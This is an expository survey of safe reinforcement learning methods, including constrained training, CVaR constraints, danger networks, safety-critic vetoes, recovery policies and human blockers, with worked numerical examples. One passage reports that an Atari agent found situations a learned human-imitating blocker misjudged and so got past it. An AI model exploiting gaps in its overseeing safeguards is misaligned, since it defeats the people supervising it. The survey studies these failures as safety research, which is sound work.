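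Even a well-damped $\lambda$ responds late. The agent can also learn a new skill that suddenly makes violations more rewarding. In an experiment from *Constrained Policy Optimization*, a simulated four-legged robot stayed roughly within its cost limit until it learned to run, at around update 350. Its costs then rose faster than $\lambda$ could adjust. Starting $\lambda$ at 1,000 in a simpler task kept costs within the limit but could sharply reduce the return. Convergence proofs don't help much here because they typically require $\lambda$ to change more slowly than the policy. As Stooke and colleagues point out, this can mean that many policies exceed the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

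### Checking each update before making it

*Constrained Policy Optimization* introduced an algorithm of the same name, CPO, that tries to keep each policy's cost near or below the budget throughout training. At each update, it looks for the most rewarding new policy whose predicted cost is within the budget.

The difficulty is that the program only has data from the old policy, $\pi_k$. It estimates the cost of a new policy $\pi$ as

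$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_k,\ a\sim\pi}\left[A_C(s,a)\right],$$

where $A_C(s,a)$ is the extra future cost of taking action $a$ instead of following the old policy at that step. The estimate averages over states that the old policy visited, so it can be badly wrong if the new policy goes elsewhere. CPO therefore limits how far the policy can move in one update. It keeps the average KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions, below a small number $\delta$. The policies within this limit form the trust region.

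The program approximates reward and cost by linear functions inside the trust region and solves for the best step. It computes a new multiplier for each update, so past excess costs don't build up as they do in $\lambda$. It then shortens the step until the sampled estimates satisfy the constraint. If no step in the trust region can satisfy the constraint, the program uses that update only to reduce cost.

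For the idealized update, without the linear approximation or sampling error, the paper proves that

$$J_C(\pi_{k+1}) \le d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon_C}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

Here $\epsilon_C$ is the largest change in expected cost, over all states, from taking one action from the new policy and then following the old one. This guarantee holds during training, but it can be very loose. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\epsilon_C = 0.1$, the second term is 140. If a step costs at most 1, no policy can have a discounted cost above 100, so every policy satisfies the bound.

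CPO does much better in practice than its bound suggests. In two simple tasks, it tracked the cost limit almost exactly. In most of the experiments, the cost also included a safety margin to offset CPO's approximation errors, based on a learned estimate of the chance of soon entering an unsafe state. But CPO takes more computation than a Lagrangian method, and Stooke and colleagues cite a 2019 comparison in which simple Lagrangian methods did as well or better. Researchers are still building on CPO, for example in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026). Because the constraint still applies to an average, it would also allow a perfect version of CPO to run policy A in a quarter of its episodes.

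### Constraining the worst episodes

Constraining the worst episodes instead of the average can rule out that mixture. Conditional value at risk, or $\text{CVaR}_\alpha$, is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of episodes. If the worst tenth must have an average cost of at most 25, the agent can run A in at most 2.5% of episodes, because the worst tenth then contains one A for every three Bs. Expected return falls from 7.75 to 7.075, and one episode in 40 still has a cost of 40.

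WCSAC (worst-case soft actor-critic) applies this idea to SAC-Lagrangian. Its cost critic predicts both the mean $Q_C$ and the variance $V$ of future cost. If costs follow a bell curve, then

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha = Q_C + \frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

where $\phi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard bell curve. For the worst tenth, this is the mean plus about 1.75 standard deviations. The algorithm uses this figure in place of the expected cost, both when it improves the policy and when it adjusts $\lambda$.

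Yang and colleagues tested this on a navigation task with a cost budget of 15. Over 300 test episodes, SAC-Lagrangian had an average cost of 14.3, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 141.8 and accounted for nearly all of the total cost. WCSAC, set to control the worst tenth, reduced that average to 14.3, but its return was −0.43, compared with 0.27 for SAC-Lagrangian.

A bell curve fits rare disasters poorly. In *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, Tetteh and Fleming (2026) give the example of a policy that incurs no cost in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in each of the other ten. The worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of 100, but the bell-curve formula gives about 63. In 2023, Yang, Simão and colleagues acknowledged that the approximation can underestimate cost. They also tried quantile regression, which estimates the cost at different points of the distribution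 without assuming its shape, and found that it led to more cautious behaviour. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) points out that WCSAC sets $\lambda$ from the critic's estimate, so if the critic underestimates the risk early in training, the penalty stays too small and the agent keeps violating the constraint. The paper proposes setting $\lambda$ from costs that the agent has actually incurred.

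Even a better risk measure may not keep the worst costs within budget. Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, two of which targeted the worst tenth directly, on a navigation task full of hazards. As the constraints tightened, return fell toward zero, while cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130, against a budget of 25. Keeping simulated running robots under a speed limit was much easier. Several methods brought cost in the worst tenth within budget at a good return. These included ordinary Lagrangian methods with a stricter target, though those results came from single training runs.

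Tetteh and Fleming argue that controlling the worst episodes requires a policy that can reliably be safe and successful in the same episode. Safe, high-return episodes were common in the running tasks and rare or absent in the navigation tasks. This explanation is plausible, but the successes were all running tasks and the failures were all navigation tasks, so some other difference between the two types of task could be responsible.

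### Why people use it anyway, including on large robot models

Constrained training requires the designer to supply only a cost signal and a budget. It doesn't need a model of the environment, a list of safe states or a way to measure the distance between actions. The Lagrangian version adds one critic and one multiplier per constraint to an ordinary actor-critic method. It uses the same gradient steps as standard neural network training, so it can be applied to very large networks.

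Constrained training can also help where hard limits give the agent too little information to learn from. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration*, train an agent to switch lines and reconfigure substations in simulated power grids. From a hard limit on voltage or current, the agent learns only whether it has failed, so they turn the limits into smooth costs for a SAC agent with a reward critic and a cost critic. The agent learns more from each step, but it can now trade violations of limits that must always hold for more reward. A large language model also suggests safer versions of some recorded actions, and a power-flow simulator checks these before the agent learns from them.

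Researchers have also applied constrained training to vision-language-action models (VLAs), large neural networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. It is hard to specify which movements are safe in every kitchen such a robot might enter, so in *SafeVLA*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) chose Lagrangian training, which works from raw images and makes few assumptions about the environment. They trained a robot in simulation to find, pick up and fetch objects, drawing on 150,000 indoor scenes. The robot incurred costs for events such as getting stuck in corners, damaging fragile items near its target or touching a hot stove.

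Total cost across the three tasks was 84% lower than with FLaRe, a leading method for training such robots, and the success rate was slightly higher on each task. The success rates are the more useful finding, since a large drop in cost is not surprising when FLaRe's training was aimed mainly at task performance. The safer robot was still far from harmless, with an average cost of 8.1 on the fetching task, compared with 43.4 for FLaRe.

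Newer work tries to fix specific weaknesses of this approach. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains the robot's policy inside a learned simulation, because trial and error on real hardware is expensive and dangerous. *ShieldVLA* (2026) tries to avoid the unstable interaction between the policy and the multiplier. Despite its name, it blocks no actions. It fine-tunes the policy without an explicit model of the environment, using a critic that tracks the worst safety margin rather than the sum of costs.

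*VLSA* (2025) makes the more basic objection that a robot trained this way has no explicit mechanism to enforce a limit while it is operating. If the network outputs a movement that will hit someone, the robot makes it. *VLSA* therefore adds a separate safety layer to the finished model, with no further training.

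## Dual-network designs in which a second network estimates danger

Constrained training already has a second network, the cost critic, but it learns by the same rule and from the same experience as the reward critic. For a fixed policy, this makes the split almost redundant, because values add up:

$$Q^\pi_{r-\lambda c}(s,a) = Q^\pi_r(s,a) - \lambda\, Q^\pi_c(s,a).$$

Suppose a risky action earns 10 but has a 1% chance of causing a disaster with a penalty of 500, while a safe action earns 4. A single network trained on both signals values the risky action at 10 − 5 = 5. If one network estimates reward and another estimates danger, they learn 10 and 5, and the difference is again 5. Both designs average the penalty over all outcomes, so the agent chooses the risky action because 5 is more than 4.

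A danger network therefore has to learn something different from an ordinary cost critic. The designs below train it on specially selected examples, over a shorter horizon, or on the worst case instead of the average. Most of them then subtract its output from the task network's training target or combine the two outputs when the agent picks an action. No threshold blocks an action and no recovery policy takes over, so enough reward can still outweigh the danger. (The dually robust actor-critic, despite its name, addresses a different problem, that of disturbances and wrong models.)

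### Intrinsic fear

A DQN can learn to avoid a disaster and later forget how. If its replay buffer holds the latest 100,000 steps, then after 100,000 steps without a crash the buffer contains no crashes, and training no longer keeps the estimated value of the actions that cause them low. Storing every step only slows the forgetting. With 50 crashes in a million steps, a random batch of 32 steps includes a crash about once every 625 updates.

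*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2016) shows this with a small game. A player on a hill moves left or right by 0.01 per turn, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The reward equals the player's position, and the player falls off below 0 or above 1. At 0.98, a step to the right has a 16% chance of a fall and a step to the left about 0.1%, so a good policy climbs most of the way and then turns back. The DQN quickly learned such a policy, but with further training it switched to always moving right.

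Their remedy, intrinsic fear, adds a network $F(s)$ that takes the state and outputs a score between 0 and 1 for the danger of a catastrophe within the next $k_r$ steps. It has the same architecture as the DQN except for the output layer. The designer must be able to recognize a catastrophe after it happens, but doesn't need to know what leads to it. Training works like this:

1. The program stores every step in an ordinary replay buffer.
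2. When an episode ends in a catastrophe, the program copies the last $k_r$ states into a danger buffer and the earlier ones into a safe buffer.
3. The fear network trains on batches drawn half from the danger buffer, with label 1, and half from the safe buffer, with label 0.
4. The DQN trains on the ordinary buffer, with the fear score subtracted from its target:

$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - \lambda\, F(s').$$

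Raising the weight $\lambda$ gradually from zero made training more stable. Catastrophes are rare enough that the program never needs to delete entries from the danger buffer. At deployment the agent needs only $Q$, because its learned values already reflect the fear penalty.

This is the penalized reward $r - \lambda c$ with a learned cost, $F(s')$. The penalty starts several steps before the harm, and it doesn't fade as crashes become rare. But $F$ overestimates the probability of a catastrophe, because half of its training examples come from the danger buffer. If danger states make up 0.1% of all states, and 1% of visits to a particular state precede a catastrophe, a perfectly trained $F$ would output 0.91 for that state.

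On the hill, with $k_r = 5$ and $\lambda = 40$, every agent with intrinsic fear stopped falling within 14 runs. In Cart-Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, some agents with a short radius survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the failed runs, the fear score rose above zero only in the last five moves, too late to save the pole. Lipton and colleagues therefore set $k_r$ to 20 to give a longer warning.

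The experiments also covered three Atari games, with each lost life counted as a catastrophe. In Asteroids, intrinsic fear brought more reward and fewer lost lives. In Seaquest, it brought more reward but about as many deaths, perhaps because trading lives for points was worthwhile. The largest gain was in Freeway, where the agent guides a chicken across a busy road. The plain DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with intrinsic fear improved rapidly. That result is little evidence about forgetting, since the DQN had learned nothing it could forget. The fear score seems to have helped mainly by giving the agent information about traffic.

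Zhu, Wu, Fu and Liu published a closely related method, the dual deep network, in the Chinese Journal of Computers in 2019. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and Cheng, 2023), the method classifies states as safe, critical or dangerous. One memory stores the dangerous and critical states that led to failure, and the other stores safe experience. The danger network trains on the first memory and the task network on the second. The danger network's output serves as a penalty in the task network's objective.

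In six Atari games, this reduced the number of times the agent entered dangerous states during training, but performance fluctuated widely and training was unstable. The strict division of memory may be part of the reason. The DQN in intrinsic fear still replays its own crashes, whereas the task network here learns about danger only through the penalty, so its own experience can't correct the danger network's mistakes.

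### MaxPain and the worst that could happen

MaxPain starts from a stranger question: how much harm would follow if the agent tried to get hurt? Wang and Uchibe (2026), in *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning*, place it in a family of methods inspired by evidence that brains process reward and punishment through separate but interacting pathways. These methods need no extra cost signal. They split the ordinary reward into a positive part, $r^+ = \max(r, 0)$, and a negative part, $r^- = \min(r, 0)$, and train one value function on each:

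$$Q^+(s,a) \leftarrow r^+ + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^+(s',a'), \qquad Q^-(s,a) \leftarrow r^- + \gamma \min_{a'} Q^-(s',a').$$

$Q^-$ differs from an ordinary cost critic because it uses the minimum. If a fall has a cost of 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, walking toward the edge has a value of −1 from one step away, −0.9 from two steps and −0.81 from three. With a maximum instead, the value from two steps away would be 0, because the agent could still turn around. The minimum therefore produces negative values that extend back from the edge and get closer to zero with distance. It also produces them where the agent is in full control, so a narrow but harmless corridor is rated as dangerous along its whole length.

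The agent then acts on a mixture of two policies,

$$\pi(a \mid s) = w\,\pi^+(a \mid s) + (1-w)\,\pi^-_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s),$$

where $\pi^+$ prefers actions with high $Q^+$ and $\pi^-_{\text{avoid}}$ prefers actions with little expected punishment. A mixture is a weak form of protection. If $\pi^+$ gives a fatal move a probability of 0.9 and $\pi^-_{\text{avoid}}$ gives it 0.01, an even mixture still chooses it 45.5% of the time.

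Deep MaxPain uses neural networks for the two value functions. Its successor, softDMP, replaces the maximum and minimum with smoother averages and introduces a separate replay buffer for each network. Wang and Uchibe's own version, klDMP, lets the two policies influence each other during learning. Its goal-seeking policy is

$$\pi^+(a \mid s) \propto \pi^-_{\text{avoid}}(a \mid s)\, e^{\eta Q^+(s,a)},$$

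and the pain-avoiding policy builds on $\pi^+$ in the same way. Multiplying is much stricter than mixing. If $Q^+$ alone favours the fatal move by nine to one, multiplying by probabilities of 0.01 and 0.99 cuts that move's probability from 90% to about 8%. The same weighting enters the value targets, so a reward that the agent can reach only through dangerous actions counts for less. A smaller $\eta$ strengthens the effect.

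Early in training, either policy can assign high probability to bad actions and distort what the other learns. Wang and Uchibe therefore blend each policy with a uniform distribution, in proportion $\epsilon$, before the other uses it. In small mazes with a reward of 1 for the goal and −0.1 for a collision, values of $\epsilon$ between 0.3 and 0.6 gave fast learning with few collisions. Separate replay buffers mattered most when the coupling was strong. Agents with one shared buffer, or none, often ended up taking risky shortcuts.

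The harder test used a simulated TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, with a camera and a laser scanner. The robot had to cross three mazes for a reward of 5 and lost 0.5 per collision. Over five runs, DQN took the longest routes and collided most. Soft Q-learning, which has a single value network with smoothed updates, had far fewer collisions but took cautious routes. The softDMP agent learned quickly, but its collision rate varied a lot in the most complex maze. The klDMP agent learned slightly more slowly at first but was steadier in the end.

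This improvement is hard to attribute to the coupling. Wang and Uchibe searched for good klDMP settings in this study but took the competing methods' settings from earlier work. Their chosen settings, $\eta = 1000$ and $\epsilon = 0.6$, also give the coupling very little influence. If the robot has ten possible actions, the blending gives each a weight of at least 0.06. The value target can then differ from an ordinary maximum by at most $\ln(1/0.06)/1000$, or about 0.003 per step, while the goal reward is 5. Soft Q-learning's results also weaken the case for separate networks, because it cut collisions substantially with one value network.

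### Adding a risk score when choosing an action

*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Security Applications With A Safety Guide* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) combines the two networks' estimates more simply. Its agents are wireless devices that choose how to move and communicate, and a bad choice can cause a collision or a network failure. A Q-network estimates long-term reward, and a second network, the G-network, estimates long-term risk. The program adds the two values and uses the sum to revise the Q-network's choice. Risk has to count as a negative number for the sum to discourage danger.

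A separate module, the risk alarm, assigns an immediate warning value to every state-action pair. The program uses these values to sort experience into a safe buffer and a risky buffer, from which the G-network learns. In a cargo transport case study, Liu and colleagues report better results than with an existing safe version of DQN.

Combining the networks' outputs only when the agent chooses an action lets an operator change the weight on risk without retraining either network. But a Q-network trained on reward alone estimates the value of each action as if the agent would ignore danger afterwards.

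Suppose a goal worth 10 lies behind a dangerous door, and going through has a risk value of −8. A robot stands one step from the door, next to a safe goal worth 6. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the Q-value of approaching the door is 9. If the risk estimate is based on the robot acting safely from then on, approaching adds no risk, so the robot approaches the door instead of taking the safe goal. At the door, going through scores 10 − 8 = 2, while stepping back scores 0.9 × 9 = 8.1. The robot steps back, approaches again, and never collects either reward.

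Intrinsic fear prevents this loop by putting the penalty inside the training target. The value of approaching then reflects that the robot will not go through the door. MaxPain's minimum would also send the robot to the safe goal, because the approach has a risk value of −7.2.

### A safe agent that imitates a reckless one

Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Safety Correction from Baseline*, go further and train two complete agents. The baseline agent maximizes reward and ignores safety. The safe agent stays as close to it as a safety requirement allows:

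$$\min_{\pi_S}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\lVert \pi_S(s) - \pi_B(s) \rVert^2\right] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\left[Q_I(s,\pi_S(s))\right] \ge \Gamma.$$

The program labels each step 1 if it had no cost and 0 otherwise. The critic $Q_I$ predicts the discounted sum of these labels, and a Lagrange multiplier enforces the required level of safety, $\Gamma$. The multiplier starts at zero, so the safe agent first copies the baseline's skills and later departs from them where copying is dangerous. Both agents learn from one shared replay buffer, and at each training step the program picks one of them at random to act.

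In one experiment, a simulated four-legged robot had to run without exceeding 1.5 metres per second or leaving its track. After a million steps, the safe agent had a return of 898 and about 1.8 unsafe steps per 500-step episode, compared with a return of 571 and 3.3 unsafe steps for PPO with a Lagrange multiplier. PPO eventually reached a return of 944, but it needed ten million steps, whereas the safe agent had converged after 500,000. Both agents were well within the limit of 25 unsafe steps per episode, so the experiment is better evidence that the safe agent learns faster than that it is safer.

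In the other experiment, a robot arm had to push a cube to a target without touching an obstacle. The baseline had already learned to push cubes. The safe agent succeeded in about 80% of trials, compared with about 50% for the same baseline plus a layer that corrected each action. CPO stayed below 30%, even though it started from a copy of the baseline.

Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that imitating the baseline can reduce reward, because the safe action closest to the baseline's is not always the most rewarding one. When an obstacle blocks the shortest path, for example, the closest safe action may be to stop in front of it instead of going around.

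The scheme also offers little protection during training. About half the steps come from an agent that ignores safety, and on the running task the baseline ended up breaking the rules at almost every step. Zhang and colleagues say they want the agent to learn to be safe, which they distinguish from learning safely.

### Does danger need its own network?

The best argument for a separate danger network is that a single network can forget the dangers it has learned. Lipton and colleagues tried replaying catastrophes more often to a single network, which did no better than the plain DQN. But their method, intrinsic fear, adds a second network and also marks states well before the crash as dangerous, keeps them permanently and trains on balanced batches. A single DQN that kept replaying stored danger states with a fixed penalty might do just as well, but they report no such test. In the maze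 experiments with klDMP, the versions that performed well and those that performed badly both had two value functions, which suggests that separate memory matters a great deal. The evidence is better for handling dangerous experience separately than for giving it its own network.

Danger labels in permanent memory can also become outdated, because each one records that a state came shortly before a crash under the policy at that time. The agent may later become skilled enough to take a bend where it used to crash, but the old label stays in the buffer, and the agent may keep avoiding the bend.

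This weakens the second argument for separation, that an agent can reuse knowledge of danger in new tasks. A fear network reused in a new task would still reflect the clumsiness of the agent that trained it. MaxPain's $Q^-$ is better suited to reuse, because the worst possible behaviour doesn't depend on the agent's goal. klDMP partly loses this advantage, because its coupling makes $Q^-$ depend on the goal-seeking policy. The robot arm comes closest to demonstrating reuse, but it reused its skill at pushing cubes and learned about danger afresh.

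A fear penalty can also change which policy is best. Lipton and colleagues prove a limit on the resulting loss, assuming that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the fear network is perfect. If the original best policy is in danger states at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the time, the best policy under the penalty earns at most $\lambda\varepsilon$ less average reward per step. The penalty lowers the original policy's score by at most $\lambda\varepsilon$, and the best policy under the penalty must score at least as high as this reduced score. Removing the penalty can only raise its score further.

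With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the limit is a negligible 0.005 for the Atari weight of 0.5, but 0.4 out of a maximum reward of 1 for the hill game's weight of 40. The guarantee is therefore weakest where good performance requires working close to danger, as in Lipton and colleagues' example of a robot barber that earns more for a closer shave.

The weights are hard to choose in advance. $\lambda$ differed by a factor of 80 between the hill game and the Atari games, and Cart-Pole needed four times the fear radius of the others. MaxPain and klDMP also require choosing $w$, $\eta$ and $\epsilon$. Finding good values by trial and error means training agents that crash. Of these designs, only the dual-agent scheme automatically adjusts its weight to meet a stated safety requirement.

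The most serious objection to danger networks as a method of safe exploration is that an agent can learn nothing from one, or from a penalty in the reward, until the first disaster. Wang and Uchibe accept this as part of their approach, in which "failures serve as informative training signals".

Sanchez, Sahin and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, object that this cannot be used on robots that a dangerous state could damage. They instead supply a few short image sequences that lead to death. A network with an external memory stores these examples, compares them with the agent's three latest images, and adds a negative reward that grows with the resemblance. In Miniworld Sidewalk, a simulated environment where death ends the episode without any negative reward, the agent learned to avoid fatal states. The result depended on the threshold at which the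 fear response began, and some settings produced behaviour that the researchers compare to an anxiety disorder. Someone must still obtain the examples, and the network would not detect a danger that resembles none of them.

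## Safety critics that veto actions, and recovery policies

With a danger penalty, a large enough reward can still make a fatal action look best. A safety critic with a threshold prevents this by blocking any action whose estimated risk is above the threshold, however much reward it might bring. As with intrinsic fear, the designer only needs to recognize a failure after it happens. If the critic's estimate is wrong, however, the veto can let a dangerous action through or block a safe one.

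### The safety critic's equation

Let $I(s)$ be 1 if $s$ is a failure state, such as a fall or a collision, and 0 otherwise. In a failure state, the probability of failure is 1. In any other state, it is the average probability of failure from the next state onwards. One equation covers both cases:

$$Q_{\text{safe}}(s,a) = I(s) + (1 - I(s))\,\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[Q_{\text{safe}}(s',a')\right].$$

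Here $s'$ is the next state and $a'$ is the policy's next action. If $\gamma = 1$, the score is the probability that the agent ever fails. The factor $1 - I(s)$ stops the calculation at the first failure, so the score never exceeds 1, whereas a cost critic's sum can keep growing. The program trains the network like any other critic, by moving its output toward the right-hand side for each recorded step.

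In practice, designers set $\gamma$ below 1, so each step between the action and the failure multiplies the score by $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a certain failure 22 steps away scores $0.9^{22} \approx 0.098$, which is below a veto threshold of 0.1, so the critic allows the action. The critic vetoes one step later, which is soon enough only if the agent can still avoid the failure.

When the car is 38 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, it can no longer stop in time. Even with full braking, it hits the wall about 31 steps later, so a critic fitted to a braking policy gives this state a score of about 0.04. The score passes 0.1 only about two seconds before impact, one second after the crash became unavoidable.

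At $\gamma = 0.99$ the same state would score 0.73, but a high $\gamma$ can make it hard to tell safe states from unsafe ones. In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) plotted their trained critics for several values of $\gamma$ and found that the danger zones around walls and obstacles widened as $\gamma$ rose.

### SQRL and practice where failure is tolerable

A safety critic has to learn from failures. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, suggest collecting them where they do little harm, for example in a simulator, with the robot moving slowly, or with a person standing by. Their method, SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning), trains a SAC policy and a safety critic on an easier version of the task and then carries both over to the real one. There, each step works like this:

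1. The program draws several candidate actions from the policy and scores each with the critic.
2. It discards every candidate that scores above the threshold $\epsilon$.
3. It picks one of the rest, favouring those that the policy considers more likely. If none is left, it takes the candidate with the lowest score.

This is action masking with a learned critic as the check. A Lagrange multiplier also trains the policy to propose actions with lower scores.

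The critic's score depends on how the agent behaves after the action, so the designer must choose which policy the critic evaluates. Suppose a robot on the edge of a loading dock has four moves, one of which is fatal, and chooses among them at random. With $\gamma = 0.7$, the value used in most of the SQRL experiments, a harmless move along the edge scores 0.26, because the robot may well choose the fatal move soon afterwards. A threshold of 0.1 would reject every move along the edge. If the critic instead evaluates a policy that never makes the fatal move, the harmless ones score 0. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore fit the critic to the filtered policy.

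This definition is circular because the filter and the critic depend on each other. Early in training, the critic's scores were so high that the filter rejected most safe actions. The program therefore collects the critic's data with the filtered policy but draws $a'$ in the training target from the unfiltered policy, which brings back some of the pessimism.

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that every policy used in the new task has a discounted failure probability of at most $\epsilon$, but only under assumptions that they don't apply to their experiments. The critic must be exact, and pre-training must cover every state and action that comes up later. Any action that can lead directly to a failure must do so with a probability above $\epsilon$, so the proof doesn't cover actions that cause failure only rarely. Every non-failure state must also have an action that can lead to another non-failure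 state, which isn't the case for a fast car one step from a wall.

The experiments used three simulated tasks. In a navigation task, a "drunk spider" with noisy movements had to reach a goal across a narrow bridge between two lava pits, or take a long way round. A four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to reach 0.4. A five-fingered robot hand learned to give a cube a quarter turn, then had to turn it further without dropping it.

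With SQRL, the spider fell 1% of the time. The walking robot fell about 5% of the time with SQRL and about three times as often with plain SAC given the same pre-training. SQRL also dropped the cube less often than any of the competing methods, but plain SAC did that task better. These figures leave out failures during pre-training, so they support SQRL only where those failures do little harm.

The threshold $\epsilon$ gave some control over risk. At 0.05 the spider took the long way around the lava pits, and at 0.2 it went straight between them. But the threshold can't be read as a failure probability, because with $\gamma = 0.7$, a threshold of 0.1 allows an action even if it is certain to lead to failure seven steps away. Srinivasan and colleagues advise tuning both $\gamma$ and $\epsilon$ during pre-training, because tuning them on the real task would be unsafe.

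### Recovery RL and the switch of control

SQRL uses one policy both to do the task and to get out of danger. If every candidate action is dangerous, the policy can at best take the least dangerous one. Recovery RL adds a separate recovery policy that learns only to reduce the critic's risk score, so the task policy just has to learn to earn reward.

Before the task begins, the program trains the critic and the recovery policy on recorded examples of violations. These recordings don't need to include any successes at the task. For the navigation experiments, the researchers started the agent in different places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. Learning then proceeds in a loop:

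1. The task policy proposes an action $a$ in state $s$.
2. If the critic's score is at most $\epsilon$, the program executes $a$.
3. If the score is higher, the pair $(s,a)$ belongs to the recovery set, and the program executes the recovery policy's action instead.
4. All the networks learn from the result. The program credits the task policy with the action it proposed, even if the recovery policy acted.

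The critic evaluates the combined behaviour of both policies, so it can allow a proposed action that leads to a difficult state if the recovery policy is likely to get the agent out.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested this on six simulated tasks. Four were navigation tasks, one using only images, and in the other two, a robot had to lift one block from a group without toppling any. The baselines included unconstrained SAC, a fixed reward penalty, three Lagrangian-style methods and SQRL. All the methods with a safety critic had the same offline data. For one block-lifting task, the data consisted of 20,000 steps, 363 of which contained a violation. In both block-lifting tasks, every method also started with 1,000 steps of task demonstrations.

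Recovery RL scored between 2 and 20 times as high as the next best method. The score was the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of violations plus one, so a single violation can change it greatly when violations are rare. An agent with 100 successes scores 101 with no violations and 50.5 with one. The raw counts are more informative. In the block-lifting task with no moving obstacle, Recovery RL had more successes and fewer violations than every baseline, but only when the recovery policy planned ahead with a learned model of the dynamics. A simpler recovery policy without a model did much worse.

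Performance on that task dropped sharply without offline examples of violations. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pre-training reduced it much less. A thousand recorded steps worked about as well as 20,000, which is encouraging for physical robots because someone has to stage every collision.

The physical test used the da Vinci Research Kit, a cable-driven surgical robot with delicate arms. The robot had to move its tip to within 2 millimetres of a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles, guided only by images from an overhead camera. The researchers first recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which violated the safety constraint. Recovery RL then scored about three times as high as the next best method. This is useful evidence that the approach works outside a simulator, but the researchers compared it only with unconstrained SAC and a Lagrangian method, with three runs each.

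Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. In the block-lifting task without the moving obstacle, the recovery policy was already active in at least 95% of violations, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to prevent the accident. The critic may still have contributed, because a warning that came too late would be counted the same way. On the physical robot, the recovery policy was not active in any violation, so the critic had missed the danger every time and a better recovery policy would not have helped.

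All of Recovery RL's settings had a short horizon. Depending on the task, a guaranteed failure had to be within three to nine steps to pass the threshold. The point robots in two of the navigation tasks had no momentum and could turn around almost at once, so a few steps of warning were probably enough. The same settings would be a poor choice for a heavy vehicle.

Switching between two policies can also be more drastic than necessary. *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics* (Chen and Nan, 2026) adds a middle step. Its critic separately estimates the risk of a collision and the discomfort of a near-collision. The system allows low-risk actions, slightly corrects moderate-risk ones, and hands control to a recovery policy only when the risk is severe. The task policy stays frozen, so the safeguard can be added to a robot that has already been trained.

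In 100 simulated trials with a robot arm, this reduced the collision rate from 70% to zero, and the arm still completed every task. In a large maze, the rate only fell from 65% to 41%.

### Resets and human overseers

Recovery RL's second policy only has to reach a nearby safe state. The reset policy in *Leave No Trace* (Eysenbach, Gu, Ibarz and Levine, 2017) has the harder job of returning the robot to where it started. It takes over when its value estimate falls below a threshold, which signals that a return is becoming doubtful. The two policies train together, so the task policy learns only behaviour that the reset policy can undo. People also don't have to put the robot back after every attempt.

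A reset policy would keep a planetary rover out of a crater that it could enter safely but never leave, while Recovery RL would let the rover in because entering does no damage. But Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that requiring a full reset can be impractical or inefficient. For example, a robot that has just poured a glass of water cannot easily put the water back.

A person can also supply the veto. In *Trial without Error* (Saunders, Sastry, Stuhlmüller and Evans, 2017), a person watched an agent learn Atari games and blocked catastrophic actions before they took effect. A network called the blocker learned to imitate these decisions and took over after about four hours. Unlike a safety critic, the blocker can learn without failures, because the person recognizes the danger beforehand.

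When the catastrophes were easy to recognize, the scheme prevented all of them without slowing the agent's learning. In a game with more complex catastrophes, it prevented only some of them, because the agent found situations that the blocker misjudged.

Human labour is also a serious obstacle. If the blocker needs 1,000 examples of dangerous actions, the agent attempts one every 10,000 steps, and a person can check ten steps per second, collecting the examples would take about 280 hours. The time increases as dangerous actions become rarer. For tasks where recovery is hard to learn, Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest the compromise of calling a person only when the safety critic raises an alarm.

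### Replacing the discounted probability

Newer critics try to give earlier or more precise warnings than a discounted probability. One approach tracks the worst moment ahead. It uses a safety margin $g(s)$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle, which is negative in a failure state. Leaving out disturbances, the version in Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, is

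$$Q(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{\,g(s),\ \mathbb{E}\left[Q(s',a')\right]\right\}.$$

This critic uses the minimum margin along a path, whereas an ordinary cost critic uses a sum. If the margins are 5, 5, −1 and 5, their sum is 14, which hides the violation, but their minimum is −1. The critic can also learn from near misses, because the margin shrinks as the robot approaches a wall, while $I(s)$ stays at 0 until the robot hits it.

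This doesn't remove the problem with discounting. Suppose the margin is 1 until an unavoidable failure $n$ steps away and −1 from then on. The equation gives a value of $1 - 2\gamma^n$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a state seven steps from failure has a value of 0.04, which counts as safe. The warning comes sooner if the margin shrinks gradually, but the value identifies the true safe set only as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

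Rao and colleagues use this critic to limit the value of the task, so that one policy learns both jobs and no second policy has to take over. They tested it in 11 simulated environments in which an adversary disturbed the robot. After training, the average cost per episode was 0.03 or less in every environment. A safety filter that switched between policies also had low costs, but it usually earned much less reward. In the hopping task, for instance, the filter earned 1,170 and the joint policy earned 3,267.

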